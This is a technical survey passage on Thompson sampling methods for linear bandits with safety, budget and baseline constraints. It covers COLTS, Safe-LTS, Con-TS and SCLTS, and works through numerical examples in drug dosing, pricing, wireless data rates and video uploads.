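Safe-LTS samples the rewards but still tests every cost against its confidence ellipsoid, so the learner has to optimise under m second-order cone constraints, which have curved boundaries. Gangrade and Saligrama sample the costs too. The learner draws a cost matrix Φ̃_t and treats it as correct, so the constraints become Φ̃_t x ≤ c, which have flat boundaries. If the set of available actions also has flat sides, as when each dose has a minimum and a maximum, the learner only has to solve a linear program.

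According to Gangrade and Saligrama, it isn't unusual for a program with cone constraints to take ten times as long to solve as one with linear constraints. Cone constraints also become harder to handle during a run. A learner with low regret mostly plays actions close to the best one, so V_t grows much faster in some directions than in others, and this imbalance slows solvers down.

### An empty set or an unsafe action

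A sampled cost matrix may leave the learner with no action that satisfies every constraint. Suppose a drug's side effects limit the dose to at most 0.5, and an effect the patient needs requires a dose of at least 0.4. In the linear notation, the cost coefficients are 1 and −1 and the limits are 0.5 and −0.4. If the sampled coefficients are 1.2 and −0.9, the dose has to be at most 0.42 and at least 0.44, and no dose satisfies both.

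The sampled matrix can also make an unsafe action look safe. In the two-drug example, the limit is 0.25, and the learner correctly estimates B's cost at 0.5 per unit dose, but the estimate could be off by 0.5. With standard Gaussian noise, the sampled cost is at most 0.25 in about 31% of rounds, so a full dose of B looks safe in those rounds even though it would exceed the limit by 0.25.

Gangrade and Saligrama's COLTS (constrained linear Thompson sampling) has three versions, which handle these dangers differently but draw the noise in the same way.

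### One random vector for rewards and costs

The obvious way to sample would be to draw one random vector for the rewards and a separate one for each row of Φ. COLTS instead uses a single vector η_t for everything, a design that Gangrade and Saligrama call coupled noise. If φ_i is row i of Φ, written as a column, the learner acts on

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t
φ̃_i = φ̂_i − β_t V_t^(−1/2) η_t  for every i.

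Whenever the noise raises an action's sampled reward, it lowers each of the action's sampled costs by the same amount. The amounts match because the learner measures the reward and all the costs on the same actions, so all the estimates share the data matrix V_t and the width β_t.

To see why this helps, assume that the confidence ellipsoids contain the true parameters, and write u for β_t s_t(x*), where x* is the best safe action. The estimated reward of x* is then at most u too low, and each of its estimated costs is at most u too high. Let w be the vector V_t^(−1/2)x* rescaled to length 1. The noise adds u·wᵀη_t to the estimated reward and subtracts u·wᵀη_t from every estimated cost. If

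wᵀη_t ≥ 1,

the noise makes up for all of these errors at once. The sampled reward of x* is at least its true reward, and none of its sampled costs is above the true cost, which is within the limit. The true optimum therefore satisfies the sampled constraints and looks at least as good as it is. Gangrade and Saligrama call this event local optimism.

Its probability is the chance that η_t reaches 1 in one particular direction, however many constraints there are. This is the same anti-concentration condition as in the unconstrained problem, so any noise distribution that works there also works here. For standard Gaussian noise the chance is about 16%. The theorems use a random point on a sphere of radius √(3d), for which it is at least 28% in every dimension. (Gangrade and Saligrama prove a bound below 15% and obtain the 28% by simulation.)

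Local optimism matters because it makes the learner choose a useful action. The sampled reward of the chosen action x is at least that of x*, and so at least the true reward of x*. If x truly earns much less than x*, its sampled reward must be far too high, which is possible only if x is very uncertain. With noise on the sphere, a sampled value can differ from the true one by at most

M_t(x) = (1 + √(3d)) β_t s_t(x),

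where the 1 covers the error in the estimate and the √(3d) covers the noise. The chosen action therefore loses at most M_t(x) in reward. Gangrade and Saligrama follow Agrawal and Goyal in calling such actions unsaturated. An unsaturated action is either nearly as good as x* or one the learner has explored little.

Abeille and Lazaric's argument for the unconstrained problem doesn't carry over, because it relies on the best achievable reward being a convex function of the sampled parameters, which is no longer true once those parameters include the costs. Looking only at the fixed action x* avoids the need for convexity.

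### Ten conditions or one

Coupling makes the largest difference when many constraints bind. Suppose x* is exactly at the limit on nine constraints, and the learner overestimates all nine constraint values by a full confidence width and underestimates the reward by a full width. With ten independent Gaussian vectors, local optimism requires each to reach 1 in the direction w, which has probability 0.159¹⁰, or about one in 100 million. With coupled noise, only one vector has to meet this condition, so the probability is about 16%.

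Even if all ten estimates were exactly right, x* would be feasible and attractive in only one round in 1,024 with independent noise, compared with one in two with coupled noise.

The practical difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because the learner can still choose a useful action when the draw rules out x*. Gangrade and Saligrama tested this in two dimensions, using 10 to 1,000 constraints that formed the sides of a regular polygon with the best action at one corner. Under independent noise, the rate of local optimism fell exponentially with the number of constraints, m. The share of rounds with an unsaturated action fell more slowly, roughly in proportion to m^(−1.3) up to 100 constraints, or about twentyfold between 10 and 100. Beyond 100 constraints, it also appeared to fall exponentially. Under coupled noise, both rates were stable.

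A third rate was the share of rounds in which the best sampled reward, from any action, was at least the true optimum. Surprisingly, this rate stayed stable even under independent noise, though at a lower level. Independent noise may therefore work for a reason not covered by the proof, but nobody has shown that its regret is sublinear.

### Three versions of the method

The versions differ in what information they require and how many samples they draw. The table leaves out logarithms and terms that hardly grow with T. Here Δ is the reward gap between x* and an action with a positive safety margin, and Γ is that action's margin.

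| Version | Assumption | Regret | Violation total | Samples per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | A known safe action with a positive margin | (1 + Δ/Γ)√(d³T) | 0 | 1 |
| E-COLTS | Some action has a positive margin | (1 + Δ/Γ)√(d³T), for the best such action | √(d³T) | 1 |
| R-COLTS | Some action is safe | √(d³T) | √(d³T) | Order ln t |

E-COLTS comes from the preprint. In the final version, Gangrade and Saligrama present S-COLTS and R-COLTS as the two main variants.

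### S-COLTS: choose first, then shrink

S-COLTS (scaling COLTS) is for hard enforcement. In the simplest case the known safe action is the zero vector and every limit is positive. The zero vector then satisfies the constraints whatever matrix the learner draws, so the set of feasible actions is never empty. In each round, the learner takes three steps:

1. It draws η_t and forms the sampled rewards and costs.
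2. It finds the preliminary action b_t, which has the highest sampled reward among the actions that satisfy the sampled constraints.
3. It plays ρb_t, where ρ is the largest number up to 1 for which this action passes the pessimistic test.

The test in step 3 uses the confidence ellipsoids rather than the sample, so the guarantee of no violations holds for any noise. The test still contains the curved term s_t, but the learner only has to search along a line, which takes very little time.

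S-COLTS takes its shrinking step from the directional optimism of Hutchinson and colleagues, but it finds the preliminary action with a single linear program rather than their intractable search.

S-COLTS also needs less noise because it chooses a drug before shrinking the dose to a safe level. In the two-drug example, Safe-LTS with standard noise tried B in about 11.5% of rounds, because it compared A only with the small dose of B that was certain to be safe. Under S-COLTS, B has a sampled reward of 1 + 0.5η and a sampled cost of 0.5 − 0.5η per unit dose. A high η therefore raises the sampled reward of each unit and lowers its sampled cost, which makes a larger dose look safe. B beats A whenever η is above −0.15, which happens in about 56% of rounds. S-COLTS then shrinks the dose to 0.25, the same dose that Safe-LTS would give.

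The difference is greater when the estimates are as wrong as the confidence region allows. Safe-LTS with standard noise then tries B in about one round in 14,000, while S-COLTS tries it in about one in five. Safe-LTS has to widen its noise by the factor 1 + 2LS/c because it chooses from a set that is too small. S-COLTS doesn't need this factor, because its sampled set contains x* with constant probability.

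However, sampling the costs makes the choice noisier once the learner knows B well. When B's values can be off by only 0.05 and the estimates are correct, S-COLTS with standard noise wrongly chooses A in about 6% of rounds. Safe-LTS does so in less than 1% of rounds at the same noise scale, but in 40% with the noise its theory requires.

If the known safe action x₀ isn't the zero vector, its exact cost is unknown. Before its first draw, the learner therefore plays x₀ repeatedly until it has an estimate Γ₀ of the action's safety margin that is between half the true value and the true value. After that, it plays x₀ whenever M_t(x₀) is above Γ₀/3. Otherwise, the sampled costs of x₀ leave at least two-thirds of its true margin, so the sampled constraints always permit x₀. The learner can then mix b_t with x₀ instead of shrinking b_t towards zero.

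This preparation can keep the learner on x₀ for more than 200,000 rounds. The rule requires that many when d = m = 9, δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.1, the measurement noise has standard deviation 1, and the rule uses the noise scale in the theorem. A learner skips this phase if its safe action is "no treatment", with a constraint value known to be zero.

### Comparing actions from different feasible sets

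The regret proof for COLTS compares each round with the most recent one in which b_t was unsaturated. The action from that round may no longer be available, which is also a problem in the simpler proof sketch that Moradipari and colleagues gave for Safe-LTS. The problem is worse under COLTS because the sampled constraints change at random in every round.

Gangrade and Saligrama solve it by also shrinking the earlier action, though only in the proof. Let b be the preliminary action from the earlier round. Since b satisfied the constraints sampled then, it can exceed those sampled now by at most the sum of its uncertainties M in the two rounds. Mixing b with enough of x₀, which has a positive margin under the current sample, gives an action that satisfies the current sampled constraints. The learner chose the best such action under the current sample, so the chosen action's sampled reward is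 at least that of the mixture.

The amount of x₀ in the mixture is proportional to the uncertainty of b divided by Γ, and each unit of x₀ loses up to Δ in reward, which gives the factor 1 + Δ/Γ in the bound. Unsaturated actions occur with at least a constant probability, so the learner rarely has to look back far to find one, and the uncertainties of the actions it played add up to order √T. The preparation phase adds a term of order Δd²/Γ², up to logarithms.

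### E-COLTS: forced exploration

Without a known safe action, the learner can't shrink its preliminary action towards a safe one, and the sampled constraints may have no solution. E-COLTS (exploratory COLTS) plays the preliminary action unchanged, so it enforces the constraints only softly. The played action satisfies the sampled constraints, so it exceeds the true limits by at most M_t(x_t), and these bounds sum to order √(d³T).

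To make the sampled constraints solvable, the learner also rotates through a fixed list of d actions that point in well-separated directions. By round t it must have spent at least (1 + √(3d))β_t√(dt) rounds on this exploration. The uncertainty of every action then shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4). If a draw still leaves no feasible action, the learner plays the next action on the list.

In the example where the dose must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, a dose of 0.45 has a margin of 0.05. Suppose the estimates are correct and the noise lowers both cost coefficients by h. The sampled constraints then require a dose of at least 0.4/(1 + h) and at most 0.5/(1 − h). Some dose meets both limits unless h is below about −0.11. Once the learner has enough data, the noise never shifts the coefficients that far, so every draw leaves some dose available.

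The learner doesn't have to identify an action with a positive margin. The regret bound holds for every such action, so the one that gives the smallest bound determines the result. For each action, the bound includes an additional term of order d³/Γ⁴, up to logarithms and a factor for the shape of the action set. (The preprint's summary table has d in place of d³, but the proof gives d³.) For a margin Γ of 0.05, 1/Γ⁴ is 160,000. The dependence for S-COLTS is only 1/Γ² because it focuses its preparation on one known action instead of exploring in every direction.

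For d = m = 9, δ = 0.1 and T = 50,000, the schedule requires between 10,000 and 24,000 exploration rounds, in which the learner chooses actions without using its safety estimates. Gangrade and Saligrama believe that most of this forced exploration is unnecessary in practice, because a learner with low regret should explore uncertain directions anyway. They recommend forcing exploration only when a draw leaves no feasible action, and suggest choosing the exploratory action at random from the whole set, but they have no proof that this works.

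The learner could also look for a safe action first. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) treats that search as a separate problem.

### R-COLTS: keep the most favourable sample

R-COLTS (resampling COLTS) needs neither a known safe action nor a positive margin. In each round, the learner draws several independent samples, solves the linear program for each, and plays the solution with the highest sampled reward. It ignores any sample that leaves no feasible action.

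If a sample is locally optimistic, its best sampled reward is at least the true reward of x*. The highest value among all the samples is therefore too low only if every sample fails to be optimistic. With a probability of at least 28% per sample, this is very unlikely after a moderate number of draws. The theorem uses

1 + ⌈4 ln(2t(t + 1)/δ)⌉

samples in round t, which makes the chance of failure at most δ/2 over the whole run. With δ = 0.1, this means 16 samples in the first round and 100 in round 50,000.

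The rest of the proof follows the one for DOSS, with M_t(x_t) bounding both the regret and the violation in each round. The bounds don't depend on a safety margin, and they are worse than those of DOSS by a factor of √d. But with nine drugs and nine side effects, the learner solves 100 linear programs, while the relaxed version of DOSS would solve 3.6 trillion. It is an open question whether E-COLTS or R-COLTS can match the log² T regret that Gangrade and colleagues proved for DOSS on polytopes.

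Chen and colleagues compute posterior quantiles separately for each arm. Several samples can replace those quantiles, because each linear program searches all the actions at once.

### When one sample is enough

S-COLTS and E-COLTS can draw just one sample per round because a draw that rules out the optimal action x* still permits an action close to it. By contrast, a single sample per round gives linear regret when there are finitely many arms.

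In the finite-arm example, the best arm, B, has a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3, exactly at the limit. After 1,000 plays, a draw one standard deviation too high puts B's cost at 0.314. A learner with a fixed list of arms must then switch to A and loses 0.3 in reward. A learner that can adjust the dose would give B at 0.3/0.314, or about 96% of a full dose, and lose only 0.036. After 100,000 plays, the loss from a draw one standard deviation too high would be about 0.004. Half of the draws are still too high, but the loss from each shrinks as data accumulate, so the total loss is sublinear.

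This depends on some action having a positive margin, and none does if the lower and upper limits on the dose are both 0.5. Even with exact estimates, the sampled constraints then have a solution only when h is at least zero, which happens half the time no matter how much data the learner has. E-COLTS would have to explore the other half of the time, so its regret would be linear. R-COLTS draws at least 16 samples, so the chance that none of them leaves a feasible dose is at most one in 65,536.

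Gangrade and Saligrama conjecture that, when a positive margin exists, R-COLTS with a single sample and no forced exploration has regret at least as low as the bound for E-COLTS. They leave the proof open.

### Patients who differ from one another

In a contextual bandit, the reward and costs depend on information the learner sees before each choice, such as a patient's age and medical history. The coupled-noise argument concerns one action at a time, so it holds for the best safe action for each new patient. Gangrade and Saligrama say informally that the guarantees of R-COLTS therefore extend to this setting with only cosmetic changes to the proof.

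S-COLTS extends easily to changing patients only if one treatment is safe for all of them, by a margin the learner knows in advance. The paper that introduced S-COLTS calls this unrealistic. A doctor is more likely to know a safe treatment for each type of patient, but the safety margin then varies between patients, and the learner can't easily estimate it for a patient unlike any it has seen. E-COLTS has a weaker requirement, that its exploratory treatments cover all directions even as the patients change.

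### Simulations with nine constraints

Gangrade and Saligrama ran their main simulations on one problem with nine action coordinates and nine constraints (d = m = 9). Each coordinate was between 0 and 1/3, and all coordinates contributed equally to the reward. The costs came from a 9 × 9 network matrix with about 60% nonzero entries, rescaled so that each row had length 1. The limit for every constraint was 0.27.

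This problem was chosen because the zero vector is safe and remains feasible under every draw, which makes forced exploration unnecessary. The results therefore don't show how often sampled constraints have no solution in harder problems, or how much the preparation needed for a non-zero safe action would reduce performance.

Gangrade and Saligrama first looked for a suitable noise scale. The theory requires the noise vector η to have length √27, or about 5.2. They tested 41 scales, with 100 pilot runs of 1,000 rounds each. At a scale of 0.5, nearly every round had an unsaturated action and an optimistic sampled value, so they used 0.5 from then on. A vector of length 0.5 has no component as large as 1 in any direction, so the condition in the proof never holds at this scale. The method can still work because the estimates are usually much more accurate than the confidence widths, and less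 noise is then enough to make a sample optimistic. Gangrade and Saligrama leave open whether such small noise has any regret guarantee.

The main runs lasted 50,000 rounds, and each result is the median of 100 runs. With one sample per round and no forced exploration, E-COLTS and R-COLTS are the same method. That method's regret was about 600, closer to √(T ln T) (about 740) than to d√(T ln T) (about 6,600).

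The violation total was much larger, at about 3,300, so soft enforcement still allowed substantial violations over this horizon. The average excess was roughly 0.066 per round, a quarter of the limit of 0.27. The low regret is therefore less impressive than it looks, because, as with DOSS, an action that breaks a limit and earns more than x* adds nothing to the regret.

Drawing one or two extra samples per round lowered regret considerably and raised the violation total slightly, according to the caption of the preprint's plot. In the accompanying text, "risk" instead both falls mildly and improves significantly, and one of the two should probably be "regret". The caption fits the mechanism better, since keeping the sample with the highest value favours samples with low costs, which permit larger violations. Most of the benefit came from the first extra sample, which suggests that a few samples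 could replace the 16 to 100 in the theorem.

Independent noise did much better here than the one-in-100-million calculation would suggest. Its regret was about three times that of coupled noise, but its violation total was lower by a factor of about 1.5. Gangrade and Saligrama compare it to coupled noise with a smaller scale. In the pilot runs, unsaturated actions were nearly as frequent under independent noise as under coupled noise, so their frequency is a poor guide to the size of the regret.

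The hard-enforcement experiment compared S-COLTS with Safe-LTS on the same problem, again with a noise scale of 0.5 for both. Neither method violated a constraint in any of the 100 runs, although δ = 0.1 allowed for some failures. S-COLTS had slightly lower regret, which the paper attributes to better exploratory directions from the sampled constraints.

The clearest difference was in speed. On a laptop, the 100 runs took 18.7 minutes with S-COLTS and 96.7 minutes with Safe-LTS, so S-COLTS was about 5.2 times as fast. The two methods alternated round by round so that changes in the computer's speed would affect both equally. S-COLTS took about 0.2 milliseconds per decision and Safe-LTS about 1.2, a difference that would matter to a busy website but not to a doctor.

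They expect the advantage to grow with the number of constraints, at least for this implementation. Safe-LTS could instead combine its m cone constraints into a single curved constraint, because they all contain the same term β_t s_t(x). This might reduce the advantage, but they didn't test it.

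## How does Thompson sampling keep to a budget or a baseline?

Safe-LTS and COLTS deal with a safety limit on each action. Under a budget or a cumulative baseline constraint, the learner may sometimes play an action that it couldn't play every round, because other rounds can offset it. The learner therefore has to decide both which actions look good and how often to play each one.

### Choosing a mix of retail prices

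*Online Network Revenue Management Using Thompson Sampling* (Ferreira, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2018) studies a retailer that has a fixed stock to sell in one season and doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. Every sale during an experiment uses up stock, so a retailer that tests all its prices before optimising may have nothing left to sell.

Suppose a shop has 300 coats and expects 1,000 customers. At $100, 20% of them would buy a coat, and at $60, 50% would. If the shop always charges $60, it sells out after about 600 customers and earns $18,000. If it always charges $100, it sells 200 coats for $20,000. The shop earns more by mixing the two prices. If it charges $60 to a third of the customers and $100 to the rest, it sells all 300 coats for about $23,300.

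The shop doesn't know the two percentages, so in each period the learner draws them from its posterior. It then solves a linear program for the mix of prices that would earn the most revenue if the drawn percentages were correct, while selling at most 0.3 coats per customer on average. It picks a price at random according to that mix. If it draws 25% for $100 and 45% for $60, it charges $60 with probability 1/4.

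A single draw works here even though the list of prices is finite, because the learner can still play an arm whose sampled cost is slightly above the limit, only less often. If the limit is 0.3 and an arm's sampled cost is 0.314, the learner can play that arm about 96% of the time and a free arm otherwise.

Ferreira and colleagues also propose a second version that accounts for past sales. If 200 coats are left for the last 500 customers, the shop can sell 0.4 per customer instead of 0.3. At the true percentages, it would then charge $60 to two-thirds of those customers.

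With K possible price lists, both versions have Bayesian regret of order at most √(TK ln K), and no method can improve on the √T. In simulations, they did significantly better than the optimistic algorithm from *Bandits with Knapsacks* and an earlier method that explores first.

### Data rates with a minimum success rate

A wireless transmitter has a similar trade-off when choosing a data rate. A higher rate delivers more bits if the packet arrives, but the packet is more likely to fail, and resending it causes delay. *Constrained Thompson Sampling for Wireless Link Optimization* (Saxena, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) therefore maximises throughput subject to an average packet success rate of at least 75%. Its method, Con-TS, keeps a Beta distribution for each rate's chance of success, samples from each distribution, and solves a linear program for the best mix of rates. If no mix meets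 the target for the sampled values, Con-TS picks a rate uniformly at random.

One of the simulated WiFi links, called Gradual, shows why mixing transmission rates is useful. At 12 Mbps, 80% of packets arrive, for an average throughput of 9.6 Mbps. At 18 Mbps, 65% arrive, for 11.7 Mbps. The best plan uses 12 Mbps two-thirds of the time and 18 Mbps the rest, which exactly meets the 75% success target and averages 10.3 Mbps. A learner that ignored the target would settle on 18 Mbps and fall short by about 1,000 successful packets over 10,000 transmissions.

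Saxena and colleagues measure violations by the net shortfall over the whole run. The abstract says that the expected shortfall is at most of order √(KT) for K rates. The theorem has a larger bound,

12√(KT) + O(K²√T ln T).

With 8 rates and 10,000 transmissions, the first term is about 3,400 and the second is an unspecified constant times about 59,000. The shortfall can't exceed 7,500 even if every packet fails, so the bound is probably uninformative for a run of this length. The regret bound, 54 × (6√(KT) + 12√(KT ln K)) for a top rate of 54 Mbps, is also about 3.5 times the total throughput of the best plan on the Gradual link.

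The proof of the violation bound also assumes that the linear program always has a solution. If the most reliable rate succeeded exactly 75% of the time and the others less often, about half of the draws would leave no acceptable mix, however much data the learner had. The learner would keep choosing rates at random in those rounds, and the shortfall would grow in proportion to T.

The simulations are more encouraging. Saxena and colleagues compared Con-TS with an optimistic method for the same constraint and with unimodal Thompson sampling, which ignores the constraint but uses the fact that throughput rises with the data rate up to a peak and then falls. They simulated 10,000 transmissions on each of four links and averaged the results over 64 runs. On three links, Con-TS's ratio of throughput to shortfall was about twice that of the next best method. On the Gradual link, its shortfall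 was less than half that of either competitor.

On the fourth link, unimodal Thompson sampling had nearly twice the ratio of Con-TS. The rate with the highest throughput there, 24 Mbps, had a success rate of 90%, so the constraint made no difference and using the shape of the throughput curve was an advantage. The ratio is also a poor measure when shortfalls are small, because reducing the shortfall from 20 to 10 at the same throughput doubles the ratio.

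*Thompson Sampling for Linearly Constrained Bandits* (Saxena, Jalden and Gonzalez, 2020) later tested a related method, LinConTS, on two real-world datasets. LinConTS did better than an asymptotically optimal UCB method at keeping both regret and violations low.

### Putting a price on each resource

*Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) replaces the linear program with a penalty for using each resource. The learner subtracts these penalties from each action's sampled reward and plays the action with the highest result. When it uses a resource too fast, the penalty for that resource rises, and actions that need it score lower.

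In their problem, the learner chooses among K actions in each round, and each action has a known vector x that may change from round to round. There are m resources, each with a budget of cT, so the learner can use an average of c per round. Let q_t be a vector of m non-negative price weights that add up to at most 1, and let Z be a fixed scale. The prices are Zq_t. In each round, the learner takes four steps:

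1. It draws a reward vector θ̃_t from a Gaussian centred on the estimate θ̂_t.
2. It draws a vector w̃_t from a Gaussian centred on Φ̂_tᵀq_t, which combines the estimated consumption of all the resources at their current weights.
3. It plays the action with the largest θ̃_tᵀx − Z w̃_tᵀx and observes the reward and the consumption.
4. It raises the weight of each resource whose consumption was above c and lowers the others, using a standard method from online convex optimisation.

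(The paper gives the covariance of both draws as a multiple of V_t, which would make them wider as data accumulate. The proof uses V_t⁻¹.)

The learner stops as soon as its total use of any resource reaches the budget. No action uses more than one unit of a resource, so the learner exceeds the budget by less than one unit. The prices are meant to keep it from running out too early.

In the earlier example with 300 rounds and a budget of 100, arm A earns 0.5 and uses nothing, arm B earns 1 and uses one unit, and the best plan plays B in a third of the rounds for a total of 200. Suppose Z is 2, the current price is 0.4, and the update rule changes the price by 0.3 times the difference between the consumption and 1/3. Two rounds might go as follows:

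| Round | Price | Arm | Sampled reward | Sampled charge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | A | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.4 | B | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.6 | A | 0.48 | −0.02 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | B | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

In the first round, the learner plays B. This uses one unit, which is 2/3 of a unit more than the average allowance, so the price rises by 0.2 to 0.6. In the second round, B's sampled reward is even higher, but the price is now too high, so the learner plays A. This uses nothing, so the price falls by 0.1 to 0.5. At this price the two arms are equally good if the estimates are correct, since 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each play of B raises the price twice as much as a play of A lowers it, so the price stays near 0.5 only if the learner plays B about a third of the time.

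The scale Z must be large enough to discourage the learner from running out early. A learner that exhausts a budget after 80% of the rounds loses a fifth of OPT, the expected total reward of the best plan. Deb and colleagues require Z to be at least OPT/(cT), so that the charges for overuse are at least as large as this loss. They also require Z to be at most a constant multiple of OPT/(cT) + 1. In the example, OPT/(cT) is 200/100 = 2. OPT is unknown at the start, so setting Z requires a rough estimate of it.

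### One draw for the total charge

Deb and colleagues draw the total charge directly instead of drawing a separate consumption vector for each resource and adding up the charges. They do this because it takes less computation and avoids a regret bound that grows exponentially with the number of resources.

Suppose there are ten resources, each with a weight of 0.1, and the learner overestimates an action's use of every one by one confidence width. Its estimate of the weighted total is then also one width too high. If the learner made a separate draw for each resource, each with a standard deviation of one width, the draws would partly cancel. Their weighted total would have a standard deviation of only 0.32 widths and would offset the error in about 0.08% of rounds. A single draw for the total, with a standard deviation of one width, offsets it in about 16% of rounds. COLTS avoids a similar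 problem by using the same random vector for every constraint.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

(OPT/(cT) + 1) d√T ln(mT/δ) ln(TK).

The number of resources appears in the bound only inside a logarithm. The bound matches that of an earlier optimistic method for the same problem, up to logarithmic factors in K. Ignoring logarithms, it is smaller than OPT, and therefore informative, only when the budget is more than about d√T, which is 500 for five dimensions and 10,000 rounds.

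Ferreira and colleagues had already extended their Thompson sampling method to pricing with contextual information and, separately, to general resource constraints, so Deb and colleagues overstate the gap when they write that Thompson sampling was unexplored for contextual bandits with budgets. Deb and colleagues' method differs from the earlier one because it replaces the linear program with prices, and its bound holds for fixed unknown parameters instead of on average over a prior.

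### Playing the baseline when the total is at risk

The same paper adapts Thompson sampling to the cumulative baseline constraint, under which the learner's total expected reward must stay above (1 − α) times that of an existing policy. The learner draws θ̃_t and finds the action with the highest sampled reward. Before playing it, the learner checks whether a cautious estimate of its total reward would still be high enough:

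sampled rewards so far + sampled reward of the new action + known rewards from baseline rounds − buffer ≥ (1 − α) × total baseline reward.

The learner plays the new action if the inequality holds and the baseline action otherwise. The buffer covers errors in the sampled rewards and adds up the uncertainty of the actions the learner chose by sampling. Deb and colleagues assume the learner knows the baseline's expected rewards, since a company should have plenty of data on its current policy.

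Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 10%. The learner has played the baseline 900 times and sampled actions 100 times. Its sampled rewards so far add up to 60, the buffer is 70, and the new action has a sampled reward of 0.6. The left side is 60 + 0.6 + 450 − 70 = 440.6, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,001, or about 450.5. The left side is almost 10 too small, so the learner plays the baseline. Each baseline round adds 0.5 to the left side and 0.45 to the right, which reduces the shortage by 0.05. If the draws and the buffer stayed about the same, the learner would have to play the baseline about 200 times before it could try the new action.

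As printed, the buffer covers only earlier rounds, which leaves a gap in the guarantee. The buffer is zero in round 1, so a high draw is enough to let the learner play an action that may be worthless. If it is, the learner's total reward after that round will be below 90% of the baseline's. The proof bounds the error of the earlier draws but not of the new one, so the buffer should also include the new action's uncertainty.

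The learner doesn't have to return to the baseline very often. After n sampled rounds, the total error grows only in proportion to √n, up to logarithms, while the surplus grows in proportion to n. If the baseline always earns at least r and the best action always earns at least Δ more than the baseline, the shortage is at most about

a√n − (Δ + αr)n

for some number a that depends on d, K and ln T. This is never more than a²/(4(Δ + αr)). Each baseline round reduces the shortage by at least αr, so the number of baseline rounds is at most about

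a² / (4αr(Δ + αr)).

With a = 5, r = 0.5, Δ = 0.2 and α = 10%, that is 500 rounds. If α is 1%, it is about 6,100. The full bound is of order

d² min{d, ln K} (ln² T + ln T ln(1/δ)) / (αr(Δ + αr)).

The number of baseline rounds therefore grows much more slowly than √T. The regret from these rounds is at most their number times the largest gap between the best action and the baseline. (The regret theorem divides by αr(Δ + αr) twice, but the proof does so only once.) The sampled rounds add regret of order √T min{d^(3/2), d√(ln K)}, up to logarithmic factors. The d^(3/2) term is √d times larger than the corresponding term for the optimistic method of Kazerouni and colleagues, as in the unconstrained problem.

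Both methods estimate the rewards without using data from baseline rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues excluded this data mainly to simplify the analysis, and a company would have no reason to discard it.

Deb and colleagues cite the strong practical performance of unconstrained Thompson sampling as a reason to study these problems, but they don't test either of their own algorithms. It is therefore unknown how far the learner could safely reduce the noise or the buffer.

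### A baseline for every round

When the baseline constraint applies to each round separately, the learner can't build up a surplus by playing the baseline, so it has to learn something in those rounds. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) presents stage-wise conservative linear Thompson sampling (SCLTS), which learns in baseline rounds by adding a small random change to the baseline action, an idea taken from Khezeli and Bitar.

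The learner plays (1 − ρ) times the baseline action plus ρ times a random vector of length 1. If the baseline earns b and the length of θ is at most S, the mixture earns at least (1 − ρ)b − ρS. This is at least (1 − α)b whenever

ρ ≤ αb/(b + S).

With b = 0.5, S = 1 and α = 20%, the random part can have a weight of up to 0.067. Even if it points in the worst possible direction, the mixture earns the required minimum of 0.4.

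Once the learner has enough data, it switches to Thompson sampling. It draws θ̃_t and plays the action with the highest sampled reward among those with

θ̂_tᵀx − β_t s_t(x) ≥ (1 − α)b_t.

This resembles Safe-LTS, but a minimum reward can't exclude the best action for long, because that action earns at least as much as the baseline. If it earns κ more, it exceeds the minimum by κ + αb_t, so it passes the test once the uncertainty in its reward is at most half that amount. The learner waits until the smallest eigenvalue of V_t is large enough to ensure this. From then on, the best action is always available, and the learner doesn't need the extra noise that Safe-LTS uses.

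The regret is of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms, and the number of conservative rounds grows only as ln T. Khezeli and Bitar's bound on this number was of order √T, and their proof required the action set to be an ellipsoid. But the constant in the new bound is very large because the random changes are so small. It contains a factor of 1/α⁴, so halving α can raise the bound sixteenfold.

In one of the paper's simulations, the baseline action is (0.6, 0.5), θ is (0.5, 0.4) and α is 20%, so the baseline earns 0.5 and the learner must earn at least 0.4. The best action in the unit disc earns 0.64. The smallest eigenvalue has to reach at least 69 before the learner may sample, even with the smallest possible β_t. The random changes raise it by only about 0.002 per round, so this should take about 30,000 rounds. In the published plot, however, the learner earns more than its initial 0.475 per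 round well within 3,000 rounds, so the simulation probably used a less strict switching rule than the theorem's. The learner stayed above 0.4 in every round.

Moradipari and colleagues also compared SCLTS with SEGE, the greedy method of Khezeli and Bitar, on 100 random two-dimensional problems. SEGE's regret grew faster at the start and varied much more between problems. They attribute the difference to the random exploration in SCLTS, which more quickly expands the set of actions known to be safe. SCLTS had lower regret when α was larger.

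If the baseline's reward is unknown, the learner can compare the lowest plausible reward of a new action with the highest plausible reward of the baseline. This comparison multiplies the main terms in the bound on the number of conservative rounds by at most about (2 − α)², or 3.24 for α = 20%. Researchers still use the per-round constraint. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies it to agents that have to maximise their combined reward, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) to learning across several tasks.

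### Protecting a second outcome

A company may want to improve one outcome without making another worse. Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, study video uploads at Facebook, where they worked. Higher-quality uploads take longer, so they are more likely to fail and users are more likely to cancel them. Facebook wanted to raise quality while keeping the success rate at least as high as under its existing policy.

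The TS-ASC method draws one model of both reward and success from the posterior. For each upload, it keeps the actions whose sampled success rate is at least (1 − α) times that of the existing policy's choice, then plays the one with the highest sampled reward. The existing policy's choice always passes this test, so there is always an action to play.

The test relies on a single draw, without a confidence bound, so it can accept an action that is too risky or reject a good one. Daulton and colleagues prove no guarantee for the method. They expect the learner to estimate the constraint accurately eventually if the two outcomes are correlated, but leave this to future work.

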